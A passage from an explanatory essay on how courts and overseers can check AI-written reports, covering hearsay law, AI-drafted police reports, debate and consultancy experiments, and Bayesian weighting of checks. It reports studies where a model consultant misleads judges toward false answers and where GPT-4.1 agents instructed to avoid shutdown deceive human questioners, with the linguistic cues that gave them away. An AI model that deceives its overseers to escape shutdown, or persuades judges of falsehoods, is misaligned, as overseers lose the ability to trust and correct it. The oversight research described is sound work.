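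If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the officer generally could not repeat it in court. Bellin proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI as well as by people. He argues that the hearsay rule and its exceptions, which courts have long applied, are surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad.

The proposal would improve on Rule 707 by covering ordinary summaries as well as expert-like conclusions, and by putting the burden on whoever wants to use the report as proof. Suppose a customer sues the company after one of the failures in the running example recurs. Under the existing exception for an opponent's own statements, the customer could probably use the agent's report of two failures against the company that commissioned it. The company would need a different exception to use the same report to prove that the other 398 logs were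 clean.

Many hearsay exceptions rest on ideas about people. Courts admit a remark made in sudden excitement because the speaker supposedly had no time to invent it, and this reasoning does not apply to a model. The exception for routine business records could admit too much, since a hospital or company may routinely produce thousands of AI summaries. A judge can reject a record that seems untrustworthy, but the opponent would need some evidence of that, and if the AI omitted something, the report may show no sign of it.

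Bellin's approach also can't make the author available. The usual remedy for human hearsay is to call the person who made the statement, but a court faced with AI hearsay can only exclude the statement or find an exception, unless an expert redoes the analysis and testifies to the result.

#### Requiring a live human witness

Ronald Coleman of New York University argues that in criminal cases the prosecution should have to produce a person for questioning. In his hypothetical murder case, robots collect DNA, drones carry it to an automated laboratory, an AI system declares a match, and a language model writes the report. If human analysts had done this work, the defendant could have questioned at least one of them. If automation removes that right, police and prosecutors have a reason to automate whatever they would rather not defend in court. Coleman thinks the effect on the defendant is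 the same whether or not they intend it, so a report that replaces an analyst's should give the defendant the same right the analyst's report would have.

Coleman also argues that access to the machine or its code is not enough. Some of his reasons concern accuracy. People can take an oath, feel guilty and take back what they said, and an ordinary defendant is more likely to understand a person's explanation than source code. His main reason would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. He argues that a trial should treat the accused as someone to whom others owe an answer, and that this requires a human accuser who faces and acknowledges the defendant.

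He calls this person a "proximate witness", somebody closely connected with the system who testifies on its behalf. Courts would choose the witness based on the principles of involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility, though this list is not exhaustive. More than one witness may be necessary. For the sample-collecting robots, he suggests somebody who helped design them and is responsible for maintaining and operating them. If no suitable person exists, the court would exclude the report.

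A proximate witness closely resembles Longoni, the substitute analyst in *Smith v. Arizona*, except that when a machine does the work, there is no absent human analyst to replace. But the practical problem remains, because the robots' designer would know how they usually work but not what happened to these samples. Coleman cites the legal scholars Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, who consider cross-examining a technician a weak test of DNA analysis because the technician is "merely a proxy". Coleman accepts that questioning a person is imperfect and suggests courts could require both a human witness and access to the machine.

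Coleman's best practical argument is that developers and police will have to build a person into the process before trial if they know a court will exclude a report that nobody can answer for. He calls this "confrontation by design". In the DNA case, a court might exclude the report unless a person had reviewed and checked it as part of the process. If that person had examined the evidence independently, the defence would have a real witness to question. A person who had only read the finished report and found it plausible would add very little.

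#### Relying on tests of the system

Others would focus on whether the system works. A person may be a poor guide to a machine's accuracy, and a confident technician may even make bad output look better. A large independent test can measure how often a system is wrong, which questioning will not reveal, and a judge can exclude an unreliable system's output before the jury hears about it. Testing could also cost less than bringing an engineer to every trial. This argument is strong for a breath tester or a chromatograph, which does the same narrow task thousands of times.

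Testing provides weaker support for AI-written reports. Each report answers a different question from different material, and developers replace the models every few months, so the tested system is often not the one that wrote the report. An error rate also describes the average case. The agent in the running example could pass a test of overall accuracy despite missing most of the failures. A judge would have to ask what share of serious failures the agent catches when given logs of similar length and the same prompt.

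Testing also does not help a person whom a report accuses. If someone loses a job over an AI-written report and objects that the report is wrong, telling them that the system is right 99 per cent of the time does not answer the objection.

The three proposals address different failures, and a court could adopt parts of each. Bellin's would stop people from repeating AI output as fact, reliability tests would remove bad systems, and Coleman's would make somebody answerable for the use of a good one. A jury would not learn from any of them why a particular report left something out.

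### Police reports drafted by AI

Questioning a person instead of the machine should work relatively well for police reports, because the officer who signs the report was usually at the scene. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One, a tool that transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. It does not analyse the video, so anything that nobody mentioned aloud is missing unless the officer adds it.

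The draft contains bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the text, confirms having reviewed it and submits it under their own name. The law then treats the report as the officer's statement, so the machine-data exception doesn't apply. If the case goes to trial, the defence can cross-examine the officer about what happened.

However, the officer's memory may no longer be independent of the draft. Officers commonly reread their reports before testifying, often months after the event. If the model wrote that a driver "became agitated" and the officer let the phrase stand, the officer may later remember an agitated driver. Cross-examination can test whether the officer believes the driver was agitated, but the officer may have no other memory to compare that belief with.

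In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept narratives drafted with AI. Officers there certify their reports under penalty of perjury, and the office feared that they would swear to errors they had overlooked. The office described one otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

#### What happened in Heber City

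The best-known error was harmless. In January 2026, news outlets around the world reported that an AI-written police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog. The story came from the Salt Lake City television station FOX 13, which had interviewed Sergeant Rick Keel about the department's trial of two products, Draft One and its competitor Code Four. Keel explained that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, and said this was when the department learned the importance of correcting AI-generated reports.

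The frog suggests that the software may not distinguish between the people in a room and the voices on a television. This is a narrower conclusion than the one in many of the later stories, which treated the frog as proof that such tools are dangerous. Any officer would notice a frog in a report before signing it. But if a character in a crime drama had said "I've got a gun", the software might have attributed the line to a suspect, and a tired officer could easily have missed the error.

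Keel also told FOX 13 that the software saved him six to eight hours a week. *No Man's Hand*, a 2024 paper by Ian Adams and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department that found no significant reduction in the time officers spent on reports. The tools and departments differ, so both may be correct. Still, checking a draft properly means comparing it with memory or the recording, which takes time, and a department that counts on large savings should find out how much checking its officers still do.

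#### Keeping the draft

A lawyer needs the original draft to find out what the officer changed, but Draft One was designed not to keep it. *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency*, a 2025 investigation by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes an Axon product manager explaining that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

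Without the draft, a defence lawyer who asks whether the officer or the software wrote a sentence has only the officer's word for the answer. For example, the final report may state that the suspect agreed to a search. If that statement is not in the draft, the officer must have added it, and the lawyer can ask whether it came from memory. If it is in the draft, the lawyer can check whether the recording supports it.

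Two states have passed laws on the subject. Utah's, from 2025, requires a notice on any police report that generative AI helped to write, and the author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. Police must:

- disclose the use of AI on the report and name the program
- have the officer sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true
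- keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report
- keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio it drew on

Utah's law makes clear who is responsible for the report. California's also gives a lawyer something to question that person about, but under that law the draft is not the officer's own statement. That is fair to an officer who corrected a mistake in the draft, but it may make it harder to argue from a difference between the draft and the final report that the officer changed their story.

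An overseer who receives an AI-drafted report signed by someone else can also ask for the draft and the recording. The signature alone shows that a person accepted the text. The draft and recording also let the overseer see how much that person corrected and whether they missed anything.

### Experts who used a chatbot

An expert witness who relies on a model can also face questions about it, and the answers can show how little the expert knows about it. *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, concerned how well a trustee had managed a family trust. An expert on damages, Charles Ranson, had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations. When questioned, he could not remember what he had typed into it, what sources it had relied on or how it worked.

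The judge then tried Copilot himself. He asked what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021, and repeated the question on different computers. He got $949,070.97, then $948,209.63, then a little more than $951,000. The variation undermined the idea that Copilot had confirmed anything exactly, though a difference of only about 0.3 per cent might not have changed the outcome. The judge held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability if necessary.

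Questioning worked here even though Ranson could explain almost nothing. It showed that he could not describe any method, which was a good reason to give his cross-check little weight. It didn't show whether his figures were right, and the judge found them unreliable for other reasons.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a case about a Minnesota law on deepfakes, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, submitted an expert declaration that cited articles that did not exist. He had to account for them only after opposing lawyers looked for the articles and discovered the problem. He explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not noticed the invented references, which established how the error had happened and who was responsible. The judge excluded the declaration, although nobody doubted that Hancock was an expert.

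England and Wales may soon have different rules on the use of AI in court documents written by lawyers, witnesses and experts. The Civil Justice Council, which advises the government and judges on civil procedure, proposed them in a 2026 consultation. Lawyers would not have to declare their use of AI in documents such as written arguments, as long as a named professional took responsibility for them. For witness statements prepared for trial, the lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence. Experts would have to identify any use of AI in their reports beyond administrative tasks such as transcription.

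The differences follow from what the reader needs from each document. A judge can check a legal argument against the cases it cites, so it matters less who drafted it. A witness statement is valuable because it records what one person remembers, and cross-examination assumes that the words are that person's own. If a model has made the account smoother or firmer, the lawyer may be asking about phrases the witness would never have chosen. An expert's report is an intermediate case, because the reader can test its reasoning, but only if the expert discloses how they reached the result.

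The proposals depend on people reporting their own use of AI truthfully, and a statement reworded by AI may show no trace of it. The proposals would still give the other side a simple question to ask the witness under oath, and a witness, unlike a model, can be punished for answering falsely.

### What a person can answer for

The overseer with the 400 logs could question several people, and each has direct knowledge of something different.

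| Person | Can answer from their own knowledge | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wrote the loading software | Whether it shortens long logs, and where it cuts them | Why the agent called log 212 clean |
| Employee who wrote the prompt | What they meant by a serious failure | Whether the agent applied that meaning |
| Manager who signed the report | What checks they made and why they accepted the result | What the logs they did not open contain |
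| Reviewer who read 50 of the 398 logs | What those 50 logs contain | What the other 348 contain |

Taking responsibility is the function a person can fill most completely. A manager who didn't do the analysis can still answer for the report, correct it, and lose their job if they were careless. But they must have had the time and authority to reject it. If the company gave the manager ten minutes to approve 400 verdicts, the person to question is whoever set that limit.

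A person can also partly explain the method. The engineer might mention that the software shortens any log above a certain length, which would lead the overseer to the truncated logs. That answer could be more useful than any of the agent's statements about itself. But it describes the system in general, so somebody still has to check the saved input to learn what happened to log 212.

A human can show respect for the affected person in a way that a model or an error rate cannot. An employee accused of misconduct in an AI-written report can tell a manager that the report confuses two people with the same surname, and the manager can listen, check the records and withdraw the accusation. If the manager can only repeat that the system is usually right, the meeting is a hollow formality, like the one Justice Kennedy complained of in *Bullcoming*. The employee would then be better off with the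 records and someone else to appeal to.

People who did not do the analysis are much less useful for finding errors in it. Under oath, they can only swear to what they believe, and the manager can sincerely swear to believe that 398 logs are clean, whether or not they are. They also cannot say whether the agent recognised the four failures and left them out, because they know nothing about its processing beyond what the records contain. Pressing them harder will not help, since they are not withholding anything.

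The overseer should therefore ask each of them early how many of the 398 logs they opened and read to the end. If the manager answers "none", their confidence in those logs comes entirely from the agent's report, and the overseer should give that confidence no extra weight. If a reviewer answers "50", the overseer can ask which 50, who chose them and what the reviewer was looking for.

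## Whether questioning helps readers judge correctly

An overseer who questions the agent, the manager who signed its report or a second model will probably feel better informed. Researchers who know the right answers can measure whether people also become more accurate. Most experiments of this kind come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

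### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer, and a judge can ask questions before deciding whether to accept it. This is the closest experimental match to questioning a report's author. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers, which is like adding an examiner who wants to show the report is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

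In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about long stories the judges had not read. Human experts had the story and could quote from it. In debate, two experts argued for opposing answers, while in consultancy a single expert argued for one answer, which was right half of the time. Judges could question the experts in both set-ups. They answered correctly 84 per cent of the time after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy.

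In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models as the experts. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Judges who could question a consultant did about as well as those who only read its arguments, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias*.

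*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from showing the judge evidence that was otherwise hidden. If one debater leaves out an awkward passage, the other can quote it. An overseer who hasn't read the 398 "clean" logs is much like a judge who hasn't read the story, so an opposing examiner who has read them could be valuable.

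### What a single advocate does to a judge

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) let judges ask questions both in a debate between two AIs and when a single AI consultant argued for one answer, so their comparison mostly measures the effect of adding an opponent. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, decided whether claims about the disease were true. Over three rounds, they read GPT-4o's arguments, which included references, and replied with questions. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

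In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. The judge then followed three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The judges were split among five set-ups, with 80 in consultancy and 92 in the main debate.

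| Subject and set-up | Judges asked questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | Yes | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19, debate | Yes | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Technology, consultancy | Apparently | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Technology, debate | No | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Carro and colleagues don't state outright who wrote the questions in the consultancies, but the judges most likely typed their own, since they took turns with the consultant on a chat platform. If so, the judges who could ask questions improved less than the debate judges, who only read a finished transcript. However, the debate judges also heard a second side.

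The numbers of judges who changed their minds are more informative than the averages. After debate, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, more judges switched, but about equally in both directions, with 16 of the 80 moving to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

The judges' final accuracy is weaker evidence. It was about 9 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +24 points. The debate group also started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve.

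The COVID-19 study shows why consultancy achieved so little. Adding up the results Rahman and colleagues report shows that judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61 to 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. The consultant moved judges towards its answer by about the same amount in both cases. Judges could ask it anything they liked between the two measurements, but this did not make them noticeably harder to mislead.

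#### Confidence after questioning

Consultancy also made judges more confident. In the study by Carro and colleagues, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and was a better guide to whether judges were right. Of the judges who read debates, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those whose confidence was at least 75.

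Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

where p is the judge's stated confidence as a probability, o is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not, and N is the number of judgements. Lower scores are better, and someone who always stated 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Their confidence after consultancy was so poor a guide that they would have scored better by always stating 50 per cent.

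An overseer who comes away from a conversation with the agent feeling reassured should therefore give that feeling very little weight.

### Whether the questions themselves help

In most of these studies, the judge's questions came together with other differences. A few researchers have looked at the questions more directly.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared a judge that read a single argument with one that could also talk to its author. They scored each method by how much it favours an honest expert over a dishonest one,

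D = log p_true − log p_false

where p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the expert's answer when the expert argues for the truth, and p_false is the same probability when the expert argues for a falsehood. If the judge believes an honest expert with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, D is about 0.29. If the judge believes both equally, D is 0, and the expert gains nothing by being honest.

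The judge that could talk to the expert scored worse than both the judge that only read the argument and a judge that ignored the expert. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave the expert more chances to persuade the judge. But the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and the test used only 100 school-level mathematics problems. People may be harder to persuade than that model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also let a model judge ask questions, in a preliminary test with a newer model, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

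#### People questioning a model that may lie

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned the problem into a game and ran it for three days at an Italian science festival. A player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Both agents run on GPT-4.1 and have the goal of avoiding shutdown, but only one is allowed to deceive. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, then must choose which one to shut down.

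Players correctly identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6 per cent, which is slightly better than guessing. Players who used all eight questions did no better, at 56.4 per cent. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for those who did not, although this gap could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already settled on a suspect, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly.

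Asking about specific details, such as times or access logs, didn't help either. This is not very surprising, because the players had no logs to compare the answers with. The police trainees who did well at judging mock suspects had evidence that the suspects did not know about. An overseer with the 400 logs can check answers against them, which the festival players could not do, but only if somebody opens the relevant logs.

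The deceptive agent's writing did contain clues. It hedged in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 17 per cent for the honest agent, and it turned questions back on the player three times as often. A simple statistical classifier using such features picked the right agent 75.6 per cent of the time. Players would have done better even by always choosing the agent that wrote fewer words, which was the right choice 60.8 per cent of the time.

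This is not enough evidence for readers to treat hedging in a report as a sign of lying. The researchers built the classifier from the same three stories and one model, and another model may lie without hedging.

### Experts that choose their own answer

Most of these comparisons face a serious objection, because researchers made the consultant defend a false answer about half the time. The author of a real report normally gives the answer it arrived at, and a good model is right far more than half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this kind of consultancy is too weak a baseline. They say that if debate beats it, this only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

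Researchers call the more realistic version open consultancy, because the expert chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues tested it with 192 people, who each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants could question an early OpenAI model for as long as they liked. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

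The researchers also coached participants to ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, to put each possible answer to the model as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and to ask for detailed reasoning. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have got 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time.

#### Errors caught and right answers rejected

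A short calculation shows how questioning can help people and still leave them worse off than if they had simply trusted the author. Let r be the share of the author's answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The judge's accuracy is

A = rh + (1 − r)c

and a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of r. Questioning is more accurate than blanket acceptance only if

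(1 − r)c > r(1 − h)

which means that the judge has to catch more errors than the number of right answers they wrongly reject.

In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the model was wrong in 192 cases and participants got 72 of these right, so c was 37.5 per cent. Their overall accuracy implies that h was about 82 per cent. They therefore avoided 72 of the model's errors but rejected roughly 100 of its right answers. In the COVID-19 study, c was 37 per cent and h was 84 per cent. Such a close match between different tasks, models and people is probably partly luck. With either pair of figures, readers would be right more often by accepting everything if the author is right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

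The objection is therefore correct about average accuracy. One-sided questioning looks much less harmful with a reliable author than with a consultant who is wrong half the time, and a reader who believes the reliable author without questioning will judge correctly even more often.

But an overseer questions a report to find the cases where it is wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly point out that a judge who always believes the expert would score very well with current models, which are mostly truthful, while providing no oversight. In the running example, the agent is right about 394 of the 398 logs it calls clean. If the overseer questioned every verdict and performed like the participants in these studies, they would catch one or two of the four failures and wrongly reject about 70 clean logs.

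In practice, a judge who knew that the agent was right 99 per cent of the time would probably reject fewer verdicts of both kinds. Accepting a failed log is also a worse mistake than rejecting a clean one, because it could mean releasing a dangerous system rather than reading a log unnecessarily. Seventy extra readings might well be worth it to catch one or two failures. Still, 70 logs picked at random would include at least one of the four failures a little over half of the time, so the questioning would have added some information, but not much.

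#### How people caught the errors

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people were right although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several lines of questioning, or both. Skilful questioning does sometimes work, then, but it worked largely by exposing inconsistency, so it is much less useful when a model repeats the same error each time.

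Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. The reanalysis cast doubt on this hopeful result, because on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Those who did well may have just answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This is a reasonable strategy for people who can answer questions the model gets wrong, but it will stop working as models get fewer questions wrong.

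Half of the 192 participants read arguments for both answers, written by the model, before they began asking questions. This made no significant difference to their accuracy overall, but they were more accurate than the other participants when the model's own answer had been wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that an opponent arguing against the expert helped model judges when the expert's freely chosen answer was wrong, but it also made them less accurate when the expert was right.

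### Confirmation bias in judges

People who already believe a conclusion tend to look for support for it and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An overseer usually reads the report before checking it, and so begins the check with a belief about the answer.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time, and the participants ended up 74 per cent accurate. A group that also received GPT-4's list of things to look up did no better, at 73 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of those suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

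Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after the online research, whether the answer was right or wrong. This happened even among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any claim in it.

An overseer who confirms the two failures listed in the agent's report could easily make the same mistake and trust the other 398 verdicts more.

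A further ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were 73 per cent accurate on average, about the same as everyone else, but their individual scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, and the top two scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to establish that seeing the answers made good researchers less accurate. This is worth testing properly, because it would cost an organisation little to have somebody examine the material before reading the report.

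A lone advocate can reinforce a judge's existing mistake. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, when judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for it, only 19 per cent ended up right. Adding an opponent reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, among debate judges who started with a false general belief about the subject, 20 per cent chose the right statement before the debate and 44 per cent afterwards, which is still worse than guessing.

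### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of forced advocacy. In their version of debate, one model works out its own answer and argues for it, and a critic then decides whether to agree. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the answer. An overseer faces a similar choice in practice, between questioning a report's author further and asking another model to check the report.

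The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. If three-quarters of the answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be 75 per cent accurate but score only 43 per cent on macro-F1, because it would catch no errors.

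| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge checked claims, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7 to +14 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1 point (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
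| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | No change | 67%, 53% |

The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. The last column covers only correct verdicts, and for some pairs it is based on a sample of transcripts.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge would be with the answer alone, and the judge has to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judges in those pairs also did less checking of their own after a critic had commented, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

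The conclusion is tentative because the experiment had only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment didn't test a good critic with a judge that checks little, or a poor critic with a judge that checks carefully. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable. All the judges were models. Human overseers may check more than gpt-oss-20B did, but they may not, because people readily defer to polished output.

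Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. An overseer needs both results, and one-sided questioning had not produced them, since people in the earlier studies caught some errors only by rejecting many right answers too. On the programming problems, judges still did worse with two independent advocates than with debate, so the benefit probably came from the criticism and not just from more text or computing.

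The critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers and seldom invented objections. An objection from such a critic therefore deserves more attention than an approval.

The 400 logs illustrate both conditions. A critic with the full text of log 212 can point to the line where the system fails, and the overseer can check that line in the log. If the critic gets the same truncated log as the agent, it will do no better than the agent did. If the critic finds the failure but the overseer only notes that two models disagree, the finding is wasted.

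### Further rounds and further judges

Elasky and colleagues tested whether it helps judges when each side can answer the other, as in a courtroom. They gave some judges only the opening statements and others the rebuttals as well. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, and adding rebuttals to the single critique made no measurable difference to the score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that longer debates had no significant effect.

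A judge could check the answers to these problems directly. In the original theory of debate, extra rounds should help on much harder problems, where the two sides have to narrow a long argument down to one step that the judge can verify. Neither experiment tested such problems, so rebuttals could still be useful for a report whose conclusion depends on a long chain of reasoning.

Discussion among the judges doesn't seem to help either. Carro and colleagues had some of their human judges talk in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Combining the judges' separate answers by vote worked better than discussion. When the researchers later put these answers into groups of three, the majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when more confident judges counted for more,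 compared with 57.6 per cent for single judges in the main debate.

Handing the decision to a model is riskier than these human results suggest. Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with model judges that had no assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, falling from 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The order of the arguments strongly influenced some small open models. When given a correct general belief about the subject, Gemma 3 4B chose the right statement 95 per cent of the time if the argument for it came first and 29 per cent if it came second. Claude showed no clear effect of order, and all these models are out of date, but anyone using a model as a judge can easily test for this effect by swapping the arguments and running it again.

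For a report like the one on the 400 logs, the evidence favours asking a model that has the full logs for one critique. If that critique cites log 212, the overseer will learn more by opening the log than by asking the agent to reply.

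## How an overseer should use an AI-written summary

The overseer of the 400 logs still has to decide whether to release the system, and won't have time for every possible check. The European Court of Human Rights' test for absent witnesses can help. In a version adapted to summaries, the overseer would consider whether there is a good reason not to read the source, whether the summary is the sole or decisive basis for the decision, and whether other checks are enough to make up for the unread source.

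### Applying the European test

The best reason not to read the source is usually its length. If each log takes half an hour to read, 400 logs take 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Confidentiality or a foreign language can also be good reasons, though an independent examiner or a translator may remove them.

Saving time is a weaker reason to rely on a summary when the source is short. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 per cent. These figures imply that a review without a summary takes about 72 minutes, which is not long for a decision that could send somebody back to persecution.

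An overseer can test whether a summary is decisive by imagining making the decision without each of its claims in turn. The two logs would prove the two failures even if the agent hadn't described them, but the overseer would have no grounds for a release without the agent's claim about the other 398 logs.

The answer also depends on whether the overseer approves or refuses the release. If the two listed failures are bad enough to block it, the overseer can read those two logs and refuse, and the four failures missing from the summary don't affect the decision.

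When an overseer hasn't read the source, a check can make up for that only if it could expose the error that matters. Searching for truncated logs, reading a sample of the 398, or using a critic with the full text could expose it, but reading the two listed failures could not.

### Finding evidence and using a summary as evidence

The German principle of immediacy distinguishes between two uses of a report. An overseer can use it to find a log, then read the log and base the decision on that. But an overseer who accepts the report's statement that log 212 is clean, without opening the log, is using the report itself as evidence.

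One Canadian court applies this distinction to its law clerks. The court told Canadian Lawyer, in response to a survey, that clerks may use the AI-generated summaries on CanLII, a legal database, to find their way around a case, but may not cite them.

The distinction only helps if people open the source. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed it. A summary also affects where a careful reader looks. Three barristers raised this concern about the asylum tool in an opinion for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their objection that the tool writes new text instead of indexing the interview, and may "filter out" crucial information.

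A wrong summary can change how people remember a source they have seen. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two AI systems to summarise two short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. When people who had watched a clip read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory shifted towards the summary. An overseer who plans to read some of the logs should therefore read them, and write down what they contain, before opening the report.

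A reference to one line in a log cannot prove that 398 logs are clean. For that claim, the overseer has to use the report itself as evidence, and needs to know how much each check should raise their confidence in the report.

### What a check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the chance that the report is sound divided by the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

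Here a sound report is one that misses no serious failure, and P(pass | unsound) is the share of unsound reports that would pass the check. The check's usefulness depends on how much more often sound reports pass than unsound ones.

Suppose the overseer starts out 80 per cent confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. The agent answers a round of questions well, as would 95 per cent of sound reports' authors and 80 per cent of unsound ones'. The odds become

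4 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 4.75

or about 83 per cent. If the overseer instead checks the report against the logs in a way that only 20 per cent of unsound reports would pass, the odds become

4 × 0.95 / 0.20 = 19

or 95 per cent. The same formula covers a failed check, using the shares that fail.

| Check | Sound reports that pass | Unsound reports that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
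|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round of questions | 95% | 80% | 83% | 50% |
| Check against the logs | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

These pass rates are invented, but the figure for questions is close to what experiments have found. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a model accepted about 82 per cent of its right answers and 62.5 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a pass would raise confidence from 80 to 84 per cent. Questions are still worth asking because a bad answer is more informative than a good one.

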